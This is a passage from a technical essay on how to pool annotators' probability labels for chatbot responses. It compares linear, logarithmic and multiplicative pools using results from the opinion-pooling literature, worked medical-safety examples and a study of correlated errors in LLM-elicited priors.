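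The logarithmic pool commutes with updating but not with merging categories. Both annotators give "fine" a probability of 0.4, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives it 0.47. If the developer had first merged "rude" and "dangerous" into "bad", both annotators would have given "fine" 0.4 and "bad" 0.6, and pooling would have left those probabilities unchanged.

The difference comes from rescaling. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.22, well below their average of 0.3, so pooling shrinks both bad categories but not "fine". When the developer rescales the three figures to sum to one, "fine" gains part of what the bad categories lost. Sharper disagreement makes this worse. If the annotators had given the two bad categories 0.59 and 0.01, in opposite orders, the pooled probability of "fine" would have been 0.72, although both annotators think the response is more likely bad than fine.

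Splitting a category never lowers the pooled probability of the options outside it, and raises that probability whenever the annotators divide the category in different proportions. This is because the geometric means of the parts never add up to more than the geometric mean of the whole. Here they add up to 0.45 instead of 0.60. Someone could therefore make responses look more acceptable by splitting "bad" into finer categories that the annotators disagree about.

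Dietrich and List describe this kind of agenda manipulation in defending the linear pool, under which nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. They report McConway's result that a rule commutes with changes to the list exactly when the pooled probability of any event depends only on the annotators' probabilities for that event. With three or more options, only linear pools satisfy this condition and preserve unanimity. Koliander and colleagues prove that a rule can satisfy both this condition and external Bayesianity only if it is a dictatorship, which always adopts the same person's opinion. So a developer who wants more than one annotator to count cannot have a rule that always commutes with both updating and merging.

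Whether the failure matters depends on the category. Dietrich and List see no reason why the pooled probability of an artificial combination, such as "snow or wind", should depend only on what people think of the combination. But "rude or dangerous" is a useful category if the system either shows a response or withholds it, even though it may look equally artificial. The developer then acts on whether the response is "not fine", so two annotators who agree about that have answered the developer's question.

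The linear pool also does badly when annotators judge several attributes of one response, which is another common design. Suppose one annotator gives a response a probability of 0.9 of being correct and 0.9 of being polite, another gives 0.1 for each, and both consider the two attributes independent. The linear pool gives 0.5 for each attribute but 0.41 for both together, while independence requires 0.25. A model trained on such targets would learn that politeness goes with correctness, which neither annotator believes. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 for both together. Faria and Smith cite this tendency to preserve agreed independence as a main reason for building their method on external Bayesianity.

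### Mennen's example and Sevilla's reply

In the 2021 blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen uses the problem with merging to argue against pooling on the log scale at all. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. The first expert gives A a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The second expert gives the 50% to B, and the third gives it to C. The experts' odds for A against not-A are therefore 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, and their geometric mean is about 1:2.1, or a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, so the three figures add up to 97.5% even though one of the events must occur. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third.

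The logarithmic pool also gives each event a third, because it includes a rescaling step. Several commenters defended log-odds averaging by proposing the same rescaling. Mennen replies that the answer for A then depends on which other questions the experts faced. The pooled figure for A is 32.5% if they are asked only about A, and a third if they are also asked about B and C. Adding the extra questions can raise A's figure but never lower it, and a forecaster who knows this in advance should already have a higher estimate.

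In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Sevilla (2021) instead attributes the problem to reducing three outcomes to two. This causes a problem even for Bayes' rule, because the probability of some evidence given "not A" is an average of its probabilities given B and given C, weighted by the person's own beliefs about B and C. A commenter on the post gives the example of a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and lands heads. This is evidence against "fair" for someone who thinks the coin is either fair or two-headed, but evidence for "fair" for someone who thinks it is either fair or two-tailed. Both may have started with a 50% probability of "fair", and both agree about how each kind of coin behaves.

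The same thing happens to the annotators in the table. Suppose an automatic safety scan finds nothing in the response, and the annotators agree that this result has a probability of 0.8 if the response is fine or merely rude and 0.1 if it is dangerous. If they report only "fine" or "bad", the scan multiplies the first annotator's odds of "fine" by 1.2 and the second annotator's by 3.7, because the second thought a bad response would most likely be dangerous. With the categories merged, the annotators no longer share a likelihood, so external Bayesianity does not constrain how their reports are pooled.

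Mennen replies to Sevilla that the mismatch arises because the experts have different beliefs about what happens if A does not occur. This diagnosis is mathematically equivalent to Sevilla's. If annotators agree on how to divide "bad" between "rude" and "dangerous", merging the two labels leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged and preserves the annotators' common likelihood. If they disagree, merging can change the pool and leave them without a common likelihood. Mennen treats this as a reason to average probabilities, and Sevilla as a reason to take care when merging.

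Sevilla's position implies that a developer should keep the finest categories that later evidence might distinguish until after pooling and updating. Sevilla learned this from a program for explaining Bayesian networks, which are models of how several variables depend on one another. The program gave very poor results when it merged outcomes before combining updates, and improved when it merged them afterwards. Following this advice keeps the distinctions the update may need, but it doesn't answer Mennen. The developer still has to accept 0.47 for "fine", and the extra 0.07 still comes from the list of categories.

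### One annotator's zero

If any annotator with positive weight gives an option a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero. Later evidence cannot raise that probability, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero. The theorem by Genest and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's probabilities are positive.

Dietrich considers a related principle, that the group should be certain of whatever any one member is certain of, and finds it plausible for rational people, since someone who is fully certain presumably has decisive evidence. This defence doesn't suit annotators well, because a person who ticks "correct" on a form that offers no other way to express confidence has not claimed decisive evidence against "incorrect", and may have clicked the wrong box.

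Probabilities close to zero cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose nine of ten annotators give an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct. The logarithmic pool is 0.64 if the tenth says one in a million and 0.31 if the tenth says one in a trillion, while the linear pool is 0.81 in both cases. Few people could explain the difference between those two reports, yet it moves the logarithmic pool from above one half to below it. Mennen points out more generally that one unreliable source among many can move an average of probabilities only slightly, because they lie between 0 and 1, but can move an average of log-odds by any amount, because they have no limit.

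In the other direction, one annotator can dominate the linear pool. A commenter on Mennen's post imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case in which the tenth person is right. The ten are estimating the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, and only the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in a common virus. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no pooling rule that uses only the numbers can treat both correctly.

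If nine annotators labeling a rare harm put the chance that a response is dangerous at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the linear pool gives about one in 100 and the logarithmic pool gives about three in a million. A developer who collects several opinions so that one person can warn of a danger should be reluctant to use the logarithmic pool, because it almost erases that warning.

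The usual repair is to set a floor, so that no report counts as less than, say, 0.01. But if the developer applies the floor to every batch of reports, pooling no longer commutes with updating, which was the reason for using the logarithmic pool. An annotator who reports 0.004 and then sees a study with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves to 0.016, which the floor leaves unchanged. If the developer applies the floor before the study, the same annotator starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.039. The developer can avoid this by deciding once, when collecting the labels, what probability each answer stands for, and applying no floor after that.

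### Yang's impossibility theorem

A similar failure to the one under merging arises in decisions. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, considers a decision-maker who consults several experts and must choose between plans whose payoffs depend on which option is true. Yang requires pooling to commute with learning that some options are false, and adds two conditions. Under Pareto, if every expert's beliefs make one plan at least as good as another, the decision-maker must rank it at least as high. Under Monotonicity, if the experts' beliefs change so that each expects at least as much from a plan as before, the decision-maker must value it at least as highly. With four or more options, the only rules that satisfy all three requirements are dictatorships.

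The result is strong because it requires less than full external Bayesianity (the evidence only has to exclude options) and does not assume that the decision-maker ends up with a single probability distribution. The decision-maker may, for example, become cautious when the experts disagree.

Pareto and Monotonicity together imply that the value of a plan depends only on the values each expert assigns to it. If a plan pays 1 when the response is fine and nothing otherwise, those values are the experts' probabilities of "fine". The pooled probability of "fine" must then depend only on these probabilities. Linear pools satisfy this condition, which Koliander and colleagues found incompatible with external Bayesianity.

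The logarithmic pool breaks both of Yang's conditions, as the annotators in the table show. Suppose the developer values showing a fine response at 1, showing a bad one at 0 and withholding the response at 0.45. Each annotator gives "fine" a probability of 0.4, so by either annotator's beliefs the developer should withhold the response. The pooled probability is 0.47, so the system shows it, which violates Pareto. Now suppose the second annotator moves 0.4 of probability from "dangerous" to "rude", so that both annotators hold 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The pooled value of showing the response falls from 0.47 to 0.40, although each annotator expects as much from showing it as before. This violates Monotonicity. Dividing "dangerous" into two equally likely kinds would supply the theorem's fourth option without changing any of these figures.

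Yang describes a case in which a pipeline may reasonably violate both Pareto and Monotonicity. There are two good outcomes and one bad one, and a risky plan succeeds in either good outcome. If all the experts are sure of the first good outcome, the decision-maker trusts them and takes the risk. If some are sure of the first and others of the second, they still agree that the plan will succeed, but their disagreement suggests that they do not know much, so the decision-maker may prefer to avoid the risk.

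The logarithmic pool sometimes looks cautious in this way. Suppose two annotators agree that a response has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous, but one gives "excellent" 0.8 and "adequate" 0.1 while the other reverses those figures. The pool raises "dangerous" to 0.15. But in the original example the annotators disagreed about two bad outcomes, and pooling made the result more optimistic. The rule takes probability away from the outcomes people disagree about, whether good or bad. Yang's defence of caution therefore can't justify the 0.47. A developer who wants disagreement to trigger caution would do better to measure disagreement directly and withhold responses on which the annotators differ widely.

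Having one annotator label each item creates a dictatorship. There is nothing to pool, so the order of pooling and updating cannot matter, but nothing protects the dataset from that annotator's mistakes. Koliander and colleagues note that dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve conditions they study, and take this as a sign that a rule can satisfy many conditions without being useful. Yang responds by weakening the commuting requirement in ways that depend on what evidence reveals about the experts' credibility.

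Yang's theorem does not apply to a yes/no question. With two options, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights always lies between the lowest and highest reports and never falls when a report rises, so it satisfies Pareto and Monotonicity as well as external Bayesianity. The median also satisfies all three, and when three or more people report, a single report of zero cannot force it to zero. A developer whose only decision is whether to show a response could therefore ask annotators just for the probability that it is fine, and avoid most of the drawbacks described here. This works as long as the annotators agree on how later evidence bears on "fine" and "not fine". They would not agree about the safety scan, because how its result bears on "not fine" depends on whether an annotator was worried about rudeness or danger, which the developer did not ask.

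## Evidence that only one annotator holds

Every annotator saw the regulator's study and the safety scan, but annotators also learn things separately. Suppose the two annotators again assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the chatbot's answer being correct. Only the second annotator then looks up the medicines in a pharmacist's handbook. The entry lists no harmful interaction, which is four times as likely if the combination is safe as if it is dangerous. The second annotator's log-odds rise from −2 bits to 0, while the first annotator's stay at +2.

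A developer who pooled the original reports to get 0.5 and then read the handbook entry would get 0.80. Pooling the annotators' current reports instead gives 0.80 with the multiplicative pool, 0.67 with the equal-weight logarithmic pool and 0.65 with the linear pool. The multiplicative pool counts the handbook once because only one report reflects it, whereas it counted the regulator's study twice.

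### The clash of weights

Dietrich and List call this requirement individualwise Bayesianity. For every annotator i, all distributions f₁, …, fₙ and every likelihood L, it demands that

T(f₁, …, L·fᵢ/cᵢ, …, fₙ) = L·T(f₁, …, fₙ)/c.

On the left, only annotator i updates, and the developer then pools the reports. On the right, the developer pools the old reports and updates the result on annotator i's evidence.

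A weighted product rule raises each annotator's probability to a fixed power wᵢ, multiplies the results and rescales them. If annotator i alone updates on evidence with likelihood L(x), the product gains a factor of L(x)^wᵢ. Individualwise Bayesianity requires this factor to be L(x) for any L and any annotator, so every weight must be 1. External Bayesianity requires the weights to sum to 1, so no weighted product can meet both requirements when there are two or more annotators.

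Dietrich proves in a few lines that no other kind of rule meets both requirements either. Suppose one did, and give every annotator the same L, one annotator at a time. By individualwise Bayesianity, each update multiplies the pool by L, so after n updates it has gained a factor of Lⁿ. But all the annotators have now updated on L, just as if they had shared it, so by external Bayesianity the pool should have gained only a factor of L. Both can be true only if L is the same for every option, in which case it is no evidence at all. The conflict arises because reports don't record the evidence behind them. Two annotators whose log-odds each rise by two bits may have read the same study or two different studies of equal strength, and a function of their reports must return the same pool in both cases.

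When only one annotator holds a piece of evidence, the logarithmic pool multiplies its effect on the log-odds by that annotator's weight. On a panel of ten with equal weights, the handbook entry would raise the pooled log-odds by 0.2 bits instead of two. With two annotators weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the same entry would raise the pooled log-odds by 1.8 bits if the first had read it, or 0.2 bits if the second had.

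A developer who keeps only the most probable label can ignore all this. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* points out that if every annotator has the same weight, changing that weight never changes the order of the options. But it can change the order of groups of options. Suppose the products of two annotators' probabilities for four options are in the ratio 0.90 : 0.01 : 0.30 : 0.30, and the developer wants to show the response if one of the first two is true and withhold it otherwise. Under the multiplicative pool, the first two options outweigh the last two by 0.91 to 0.60, so the developer shows the response. The logarithmic pool takes square roots before adding, so the last two outweigh the first two by 1.10 to 1.05 and the developer withholds it.

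### A prior counted several times

Even when all the new evidence is private, annotators usually share some background. Suppose everyone on a project knows that the chatbot's medical answers are right 80% of the time, and ten annotators know nothing else about the item. Each reports 0.8, or +2 bits. The multiplicative pool adds these up to +20 bits, or odds of about a million to one, even though the ten annotators together know only the base rate.

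The remedy is to divide out the surplus copies of the prior. Suppose the annotators share a prior p, and their private evidence is independent given the truth. This means that for someone who knew which option was true, one annotator's findings would give no further clue to another's. Annotator i's report is then proportional to p(x)Lᵢ(x), so the product of the reports contains n copies of p. Keeping one gives

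P(x) = c × f₁(x) × … × fₙ(x) / p(x)^(n−1).

The developer adds up the reports in log-odds and subtracts n−1 times the log-odds of the prior. For the ten uninformed annotators, this gives 20 − 18 = +2 bits, or a probability of 0.8.

Statisticians use the same correction to join separate models of one quantity. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2018), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, extend it to models whose priors differ, such as two models of a flu pandemic that implied different priors for a figure on intensive-care admissions. They divide out each model's prior and multiply what remains by a single pooled prior. A developer could do this for annotators who started from different base rates, but would still need a rule for pooling the priors, which Goudie and colleagues leave to judgement.

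The corrected product can also handle shared evidence, provided the developer updates p along with the reports. A study that everyone reads adds two bits to each of the n reports and two bits to p, so the total rises by 2n − 2(n−1) = 2 bits. A handbook entry that only one annotator has read changes one report and leaves p alone, so it also counts once. This doesn't contradict Dietrich's proof, which concerns functions of the current reports, because here the developer also keeps track of what the annotators have in common. However, the effect of an error in p grows with the size of the panel. With ten annotators, overestimating p by half a bit of log-odds lowers the result by 4.5 bits.

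### Dietrich's six cases

Dietrich distinguishes six kinds of group Bayesianism, which differ in how many members learn the evidence and in whether the group's model can represent it. A model represents evidence if learning it amounts to ruling out some of the possibilities to which the group assigns probabilities. The table gives the weights a rescaled product must have in each case.

| Who learns the evidence | The model represents it | The model does not represent it |
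|---|---|---|
| Everyone | At least one positive weight | Weights that sum to one |
| One member | Every weight positive | Every weight equal to one |
| Any number of members | Every weight positive | No rule works |

The theorems assume at least three possibilities, including one that nobody has ruled out. Most also assume that small changes in the reports never make the pool jump, and that if every annotator finds all the possibilities equally likely, the pool assigns them equal probability. The impossibility result in the last cell needs neither of these extra assumptions.

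The middle column is lenient because an option's product is zero if any annotator rules it out, whether that annotator's weight is 0.1 or 1.

Most labelling projects belong in the last cell, because annotators don't assign probabilities to what handbooks contain, and they share only some of their evidence. A strict Bayesian might say that they share none. In Dietrich's example, two people watch a car arrive from slightly different angles, so they learn slightly different things.

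Dietrich attributes the impossibility to the group assigning probabilities to too few things, and does not conclude that groups cannot be rational. If annotators gave probabilities to every combination of whether the answer is correct and what each relevant handbook and study contains, each discovery would rule out some combinations, and a logarithmic pool with positive weights would respond correctly to every discovery.

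### When evidence rules things out

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the logarithmic pool for cases where each person holds private evidence. They imagine people who start with a common prior, each privately learn a true fact that rules out some possibilities, and then report their full updated distributions. The logarithmic pool of those reports is what a single Bayesian would believe after learning all the facts.

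One of their examples has four equally likely possibilities. Suppose a chatbot's answer has four sentences and contains one mistake. One annotator has ruled out the fourth sentence and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Another has learned that the mistake is in the first or fourth sentence and gives each a probability of 1/2. Their combined evidence shows that the mistake is in the first sentence, and the logarithmic pool gives that sentence a probability of 1. The linear pool gives it 0.42 and gives 0.25 to the fourth sentence, which one annotator has ruled out.

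The proof has two cases. If a possibility survives everyone's evidence, each person's updated probability for it is its prior probability divided by a constant, and a weighted geometric mean of these probabilities, with weights that sum to one, is proportional to the prior. If anyone has ruled a possibility out, its pooled probability is zero. Here that zero is how the annotator's evidence enters the pool, although a zero looked like a defect when the annotator might have clicked the wrong box.

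This also explains how a pool can be more confident than any of its members. One annotator gives a probability of 2/3 to the mistake being in the first or third sentence, the other gives it 1/2, and the pool gives it 1. A linear pool, by contrast, always stays between the lowest and highest reports. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that the weights make no difference. Any nonzero weights that sum to one give the same result, even if the best-informed person has the smallest weight.

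Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, object that other rules pass the same test. Harmonic pooling, which divides the product of two people's probabilities by their sum before rescaling, gives identical results in these cases and different ones elsewhere. They also object that when people have different priors, the logarithmic pool mixes the priors as well as the evidence, but someone may want a colleague's evidence without the colleague's prior. Finally, they point out that reports this detailed already reveal what each person has learned, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence itself.

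For labelling, this last objection seems to me decisive in practice.

A form with a field for the probability of every combination of answers and sources would be far longer than a single box for what the annotator had looked up.

### When evidence shifts the odds

Pettigrew and Weisberg also study less detailed reports. Two people start with the same prior and separately toss the same coin 100 times. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Each then reports a distribution over the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Someone who had seen all the tosses would have counted 100 heads in 200. The equal-weight logarithmic pool is instead exactly the distribution of someone who had seen 50 heads in 100.

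The pool is centered at 0.5, as the combined evidence supports, but it is as wide as if half the tosses had been discarded. With a uniform prior, its standard deviation is about 0.049, whereas using all 200 tosses would give 0.035. The linear pool does worse because it peaks near 0.3 and 0.7 and puts little probability at 0.5.

The logarithmic pool loses half the data because of its weights. If the coin's bias is b, the two samples have likelihoods proportional to b⁷⁰(1−b)³⁰ and b³⁰(1−b)⁷⁰. Their product is b¹⁰⁰(1−b)¹⁰⁰, but giving each person a weight of one half takes the square root, leaving b⁵⁰(1−b)⁵⁰. With fifty people, each weight is one fiftieth, so the pool keeps only one fiftieth of the data.

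This result explains some puzzling simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven, in which simulated people tossed a coin privately, updated on what they saw, and pooled their opinions geometrically. Groups became more accurate when their members gave extra probability to whichever hypothesis best fitted their own tosses, instead of following Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that pooling had weakened everyone's evidence, and that exaggerating it beforehand partly made up for this. In their own simulations, exaggerating helped groups of fifty, but Bayes' rule did best in groups of five. They show that if everyone pools with everyone, a group of fifty does best by counting each toss fifty times before pooling.

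Weights of one would keep all the data, but they work only if people pool once. Suppose two people each toss a coin once, pool, toss again and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice, so one toss in four lands heads. With weights of one, the second round counts the first two tosses twice, because both people's beliefs already include them, and both end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses. With weights of one half, the proportion stays at one in four, but the four tosses count as only two. A developer who shows annotators one another's answers and invites them to revise creates the same double-counting problem, because each revised report already includes other people's evidence.

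### Consulting people one after another

Labels often arrive one at a time, and a developer might update a running estimate after each. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) ask which rule for merging probabilities gives the same result whatever order the sources are consulted in. In their example, a reader gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election, and a newspaper columnist gives 80%. The reader merges the two and adjusts other opinions by Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. A second columnist then gives a 60% chance to a candidate for another seat.

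Suppose the reader initially gives a probability of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first wins, 0.2 that only the second wins and 0.4 that neither does. If the reader averages at each step, the second candidate's chance ends at 0.59 or 0.63, depending on which column the reader saw first. With the multiplicative pool, which merges 40% and 80% into 73%, that chance ends at 0.72 either way, because each report multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

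Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that only the multiplicative pool guarantees this, among rules that depend only on the two probabilities and meet four conditions. The rule must treat both people alike, respond continuously to their reports, return 0.5 when both report 0.5, and give a higher result when one report rises while the other stays at 0.5. They don't recommend it for every case, because treating both people alike makes sense only if they are equally competent and well informed. Sometimes the order should also matter, as with a pundit who gives wild answers out of annoyance at being consulted second.

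The two orders can agree and still give the wrong result, because both columnists may have relied on the same poll. The multiplicative pool also treats the odds in a report as a likelihood ratio, so a report of 0.5 changes nothing. That is correct for an annotator who began at even odds. But an annotator who began from an 80% base rate and now reports 0.5 has found two bits of evidence against the answer. The developer can recover that evidence only by correcting for the annotator's prior.

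### Combining evidence instead of probabilities

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that a list of probabilities is the wrong starting point. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both give the next toss a 0.3 chance of landing heads, so any average of their figures is 0.3. But that figure doesn't determine how the group should respond to new evidence. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the observed frequency would be 13 in 20 (0.65) on Beatrice's evidence alone and 43 in 120 (0.36) on their combined evidence.

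Babic and colleagues' evidence-first method pools the observations and derives the group's probabilities from them, following the principle "do not leave anything out, do not overcount". If Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, the group has seen 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Ahmed also saw all of Beatrice's tosses, the group has seen 30 heads in 100. The method works only when people can share their evidence and identify the overlap. Two doctors could do this if both took a patient's temperature before one ran clinical tests and the other ran molecular tests. When nobody knows what evidence the reports are based on, Babic and colleagues offer the method only as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable.

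The coin also shows a limit of the multiplicative pool, which turns two reports of 0.3 into 0.16 even though nothing Ahmed or Beatrice saw suggests that the coin lands heads 16% of the time. Their tosses are evidence about the coin's bias and are not independent given the result of the next toss. Whether two medicines are safe together is a fixed fact, so separate pieces of evidence about it can accumulate. A label that estimates a proportion, such as the share of users who would find a joke offensive, is more like the coin, and averaging can be right for it. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that when two people have samples of equal size and a common prior from a standard family, pooling their distributions over the bias logarithmically gives the average of their predictions for the next toss.

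### Shared errors

Multiplying reports also assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they all believe the same myth about the two medicines, each new report raises the probability that the multiplicative pool assigns to the myth.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, measured how badly this assumption fails when language models replace human experts. Statisticians with little data sometimes ask a model to guess how strongly each feature affects an outcome, such as how much floor area affects a house's price, and to say how uncertain each guess is. They then use the answers as a prior for a regression. Some ask a model repeatedly, or ask several models, and combine the answers as if they were independent.

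Zou and Liu put such questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used six benchmarks, on subjects including house prices, diabetes and breast cancer. One contained 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026. They asked only Gemini about these sales, which were too recent for it to have memorised. As a control, they repeated the questions with the feature names hidden, and Claude then gave the same uninformative answer every time. They measured each guess's error against the coefficients fitted to the full data or, in the artificial tests, those they had set themselves.

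The errors were almost the same from one answer to the next. Their average correlation was 0.93 to 0.99 across all answers (depending on the benchmark), 0.89 to 0.99 across the two companies' models, and 0.92 to 0.99 across rewordings of the question. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

Much of the error arose because the models reported how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, while a regression coefficient measures a feature's effect with the other features held fixed. Removing this part of the error lowered the correlations between models from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78, but they stayed at 0.96–0.99 on a test with randomly chosen coefficients.

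A theorem in the same paper describes the consequence for pooling. Zou and Liu call the pool logarithmic, but its weights are all one, so it is the multiplicative pool. Suppose each of K reports equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the prior treats all values as equally likely. The multiplicative pool is then the correct posterior, and its variance is proportional to 1/K. If the reports also share a fixed bias, the variance shrinks just as fast, but the pool's centre converges on the truth plus the bias, so the chance that its stated interval contains the truth falls towards zero as K grows.

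For example, suppose each report has a standard deviation of 1 and all of them share a bias of 1. After 100 reports, the multiplicative pool has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its centre is about ten standard deviations from the truth. A logarithmic pool with weights of 1/100 has the same centre, and therefore the same bias, but its standard deviation stays at 1, so the truth is only about one standard deviation away.

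The same collapse occurred with up to 20 real answers from Gemini. Zou and Liu recommend averaging the guesses, keeping their full spread, and treating all answers, rewordings and companies' models as dependent. Multiplying Claude's answers beat averaging on the diabetes data, where the guesses were already good, but did badly on the test with random coefficients.

Most of these measurements come from the smaller model, and Zou and Liu did not test whether the leading models of different companies share errors to the same degree. The task was to guess coefficients, not to label items, and people with different training may share fewer mistakes. But a developer who adds labels from several models, or from several prompts to one model, should not assume that each label is independent evidence.

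Between full independence and full overlap, the right weight lies between those of the two pools. For n reports with normal errors of equal size, a correlation of ρ between each pair and no prior information, it is

w = 1 / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

This weight is 1 when the errors are independent and 1/n when they are identical. With 20 reports and a correlation of 0.93, it is 0.054, close to the logarithmic pool's 0.05.

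### Annotators who read the same item

Annotators who judge the same chatbot answer share that answer, the project's instructions and a lot of common knowledge. They differ in their training and in what they look up. The corrected product is the appropriate rule for a question with a fixed answer, with p standing for what the shared material supports.

Suppose the answer and the package leaflet together support a probability of 0.8, or +2 bits. One annotator has also read a reassuring handbook entry, worth +2 bits, and reports +4. The other has treated a patient who reacted badly, worth −3 bits, and reports −1. The corrected product adds the two reports and subtracts the shared 2 bits, which gives 4 − 1 − 2 = +1 bit, or 0.67. The multiplicative pool gives 0.89 because it counts those 2 bits twice, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.74 because it halves the weight of each annotator's private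 evidence.

The developer could estimate the shared part of the evidence by having a few annotators judge the item without looking anything up. Their evidence would be largely the same, so a logarithmic pool suits their reports. The developer could also ask the other annotators to list their sources, which would show whether two of them had consulted the same handbook.

Without this information, the logarithmic pool is the safer default. It counts the shared material once and errs by staying too close to what everyone already thought, whereas the multiplicative pool's error grows with every annotator added. The logarithmic pool can still dilute a warning that only one annotator can give, so when a report differs greatly from the others, the developer should ask what it is based on before pooling it. How far to raise the weights above 1/n depends on how often the annotators are wrong on the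 same items, which the developer can learn only from items whose answers are known.

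## Evidence about which annotators are reliable

A logarithmic pool with fixed weights commutes with updating, but it leaves each annotator's influence unchanged by the evidence. If the evidence shows that one annotator predicts better than another, this looks like a mistake. This objection is more serious than those about zeros or merged categories, because it counts against external Bayesianity itself, not just one rule that satisfies it.

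### Fixed weights

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, AlexMennen calls external Bayesianity "actively undesirable" for pools that treat experts symmetrically. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, and the first had given a higher probability than the second to the evidence that then arrives. The first has gained credibility, so Mennen would pool the updated opinions with weights of, say, two thirds and one third, whereas external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay equal.

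The regulator's study is evidence about which annotators are reliable, since the first annotator gave its result a probability of 0.68 and the second gave it 0.32. The last column of the table uses these probabilities as the new weights.

| Pooling rule | Pool-then-update | Update-then-pool, equal weights | Update-then-pool, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

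With the new weights, the linear pool commutes with updating and the logarithmic pool no longer does. Mennen concludes that averaging probabilities handles new evidence correctly if the weights change with the evidence, while averaging log-odds does so only by ignoring what the evidence shows about the experts.

A defender of the logarithmic pool can answer this, at least on the single question of whether the combination is safe. If the developer accepted 0.5 as the probability of safety before the study, a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 0.80, whatever else the study reveals. Raising it to 0.87 would take a ratio of about 6.6. The annotators agree about how the study works, so the first predicted its result better only because that annotator thought the combination more likely to be safe. A developer who updates on the study and then also shifts weight to the first annotator in a logarithmic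 pool counts the same evidence of safety twice.

This answer doesn't extend to other questions. Suppose the same annotators gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to an answer about a different pair of medicines. The study doesn't cover those medicines, but if it suggests that the first annotator is better informed in general, the pooled probability should move towards 0.3. The equal-weight logarithmic pool stays at 0.5, however many studies suggest this.

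### Alice and Bob

Yang gives an example in which the experts differ much more. Alice and Bob are judging whether a disease outbreak will be absent, mild or severe. Alice's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Bob is certain that the outbreak will be severe. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe.

Averaging the updated opinions with equal weights gives "mild" a probability of 1/2. Averaging the original opinions gives the three options 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, and ruling out the first option then leaves "mild" with 1/11. Yang finds the lower figure reasonable because Alice gave only a 0.1 chance to the first option being false, which Bob was sure of, and that is a reason to trust her less. Someone who sees only the updated opinions can't tell that the evidence surprised her. The logarithmic pool gives no answer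 in either order, because each option gets zero probability from at least one expert.

Yang adds that the lower figure might be unfair to Alice if the decision-maker were choosing on behalf of Alice and Bob, rather than just using them as sources of information. A developer who wants to know whether two medicines are safe is using annotators as sources, so fairness to the less accurate one is no reason to keep the weights equal.

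In Yang's second experiment, the two experts predict the evidence equally well. Alice and Bob disagree about whether a patient is healthy, and they order a test that both give a 1/2 probability of being favourable. The result is favourable, and Alice now gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.8. After an unfavourable result, Alice would have said 0.5 and Bob 0. Someone who knows this can see that both experts' opinions depended on the result, but someone who sees only 0.9 and 0.8 can't rule out that Alice would have said 0.9 whatever the test showed. A cautious decision-maker might therefore rely less on the updated opinions when given nothing else.

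The same worry applies to annotators. An annotator who reports 0.9 after reading the regulator's study may have been persuaded by it, or may report 0.9 for every answer. The developer can tell which by looking at that annotator's reports on other items, or by collecting a report both before and after the annotator reads the study.

### Why new weights make the linear pool commute

Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, derive the new weights from Bayes' rule by treating "which annotator is right" as a second unknown, alongside the safety of the medicines. Let wᵢ be the probability that annotator i is the right one, and suppose that if so, annotator i's probabilities are the correct ones to use. The probability of the study's result is then cᵢ, the probability that annotator i gave it. After the study, the probability that annotator i is the right one becomes

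wᵢcᵢ / (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ).

With equal starting weights, this gives the weights of 0.68 and 0.32 in the table. Updating the old average also gives 0.80 because it is the same calculation summed over the annotators.

The same formula limits how much one question can reveal about the annotators. If reassuring studies kept arriving, both annotators would become almost certain of the answer, and the weights would approach 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities they originally gave to the truth. But because the annotators would then nearly agree, the weights would hardly affect the pooled belief, so they are mainly useful on other questions.

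If the developer linearly pools the annotators' joint probabilities, meaning their probabilities for every combination of answers, then evidence about who is reliable on one question can also change the pooled probabilities for other questions. In the earlier example, one annotator gave 0.9 to both "correct" and "polite", and the other gave 0.1 to each. Learning that the response is correct favours the first annotator, so the pooled probability of "polite" rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Linking the two attributes in this way is sensible if someone who judges correctness well is also likely to judge politeness well, but a mistake if the two skills are unrelated.

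### When every annotator is partly right

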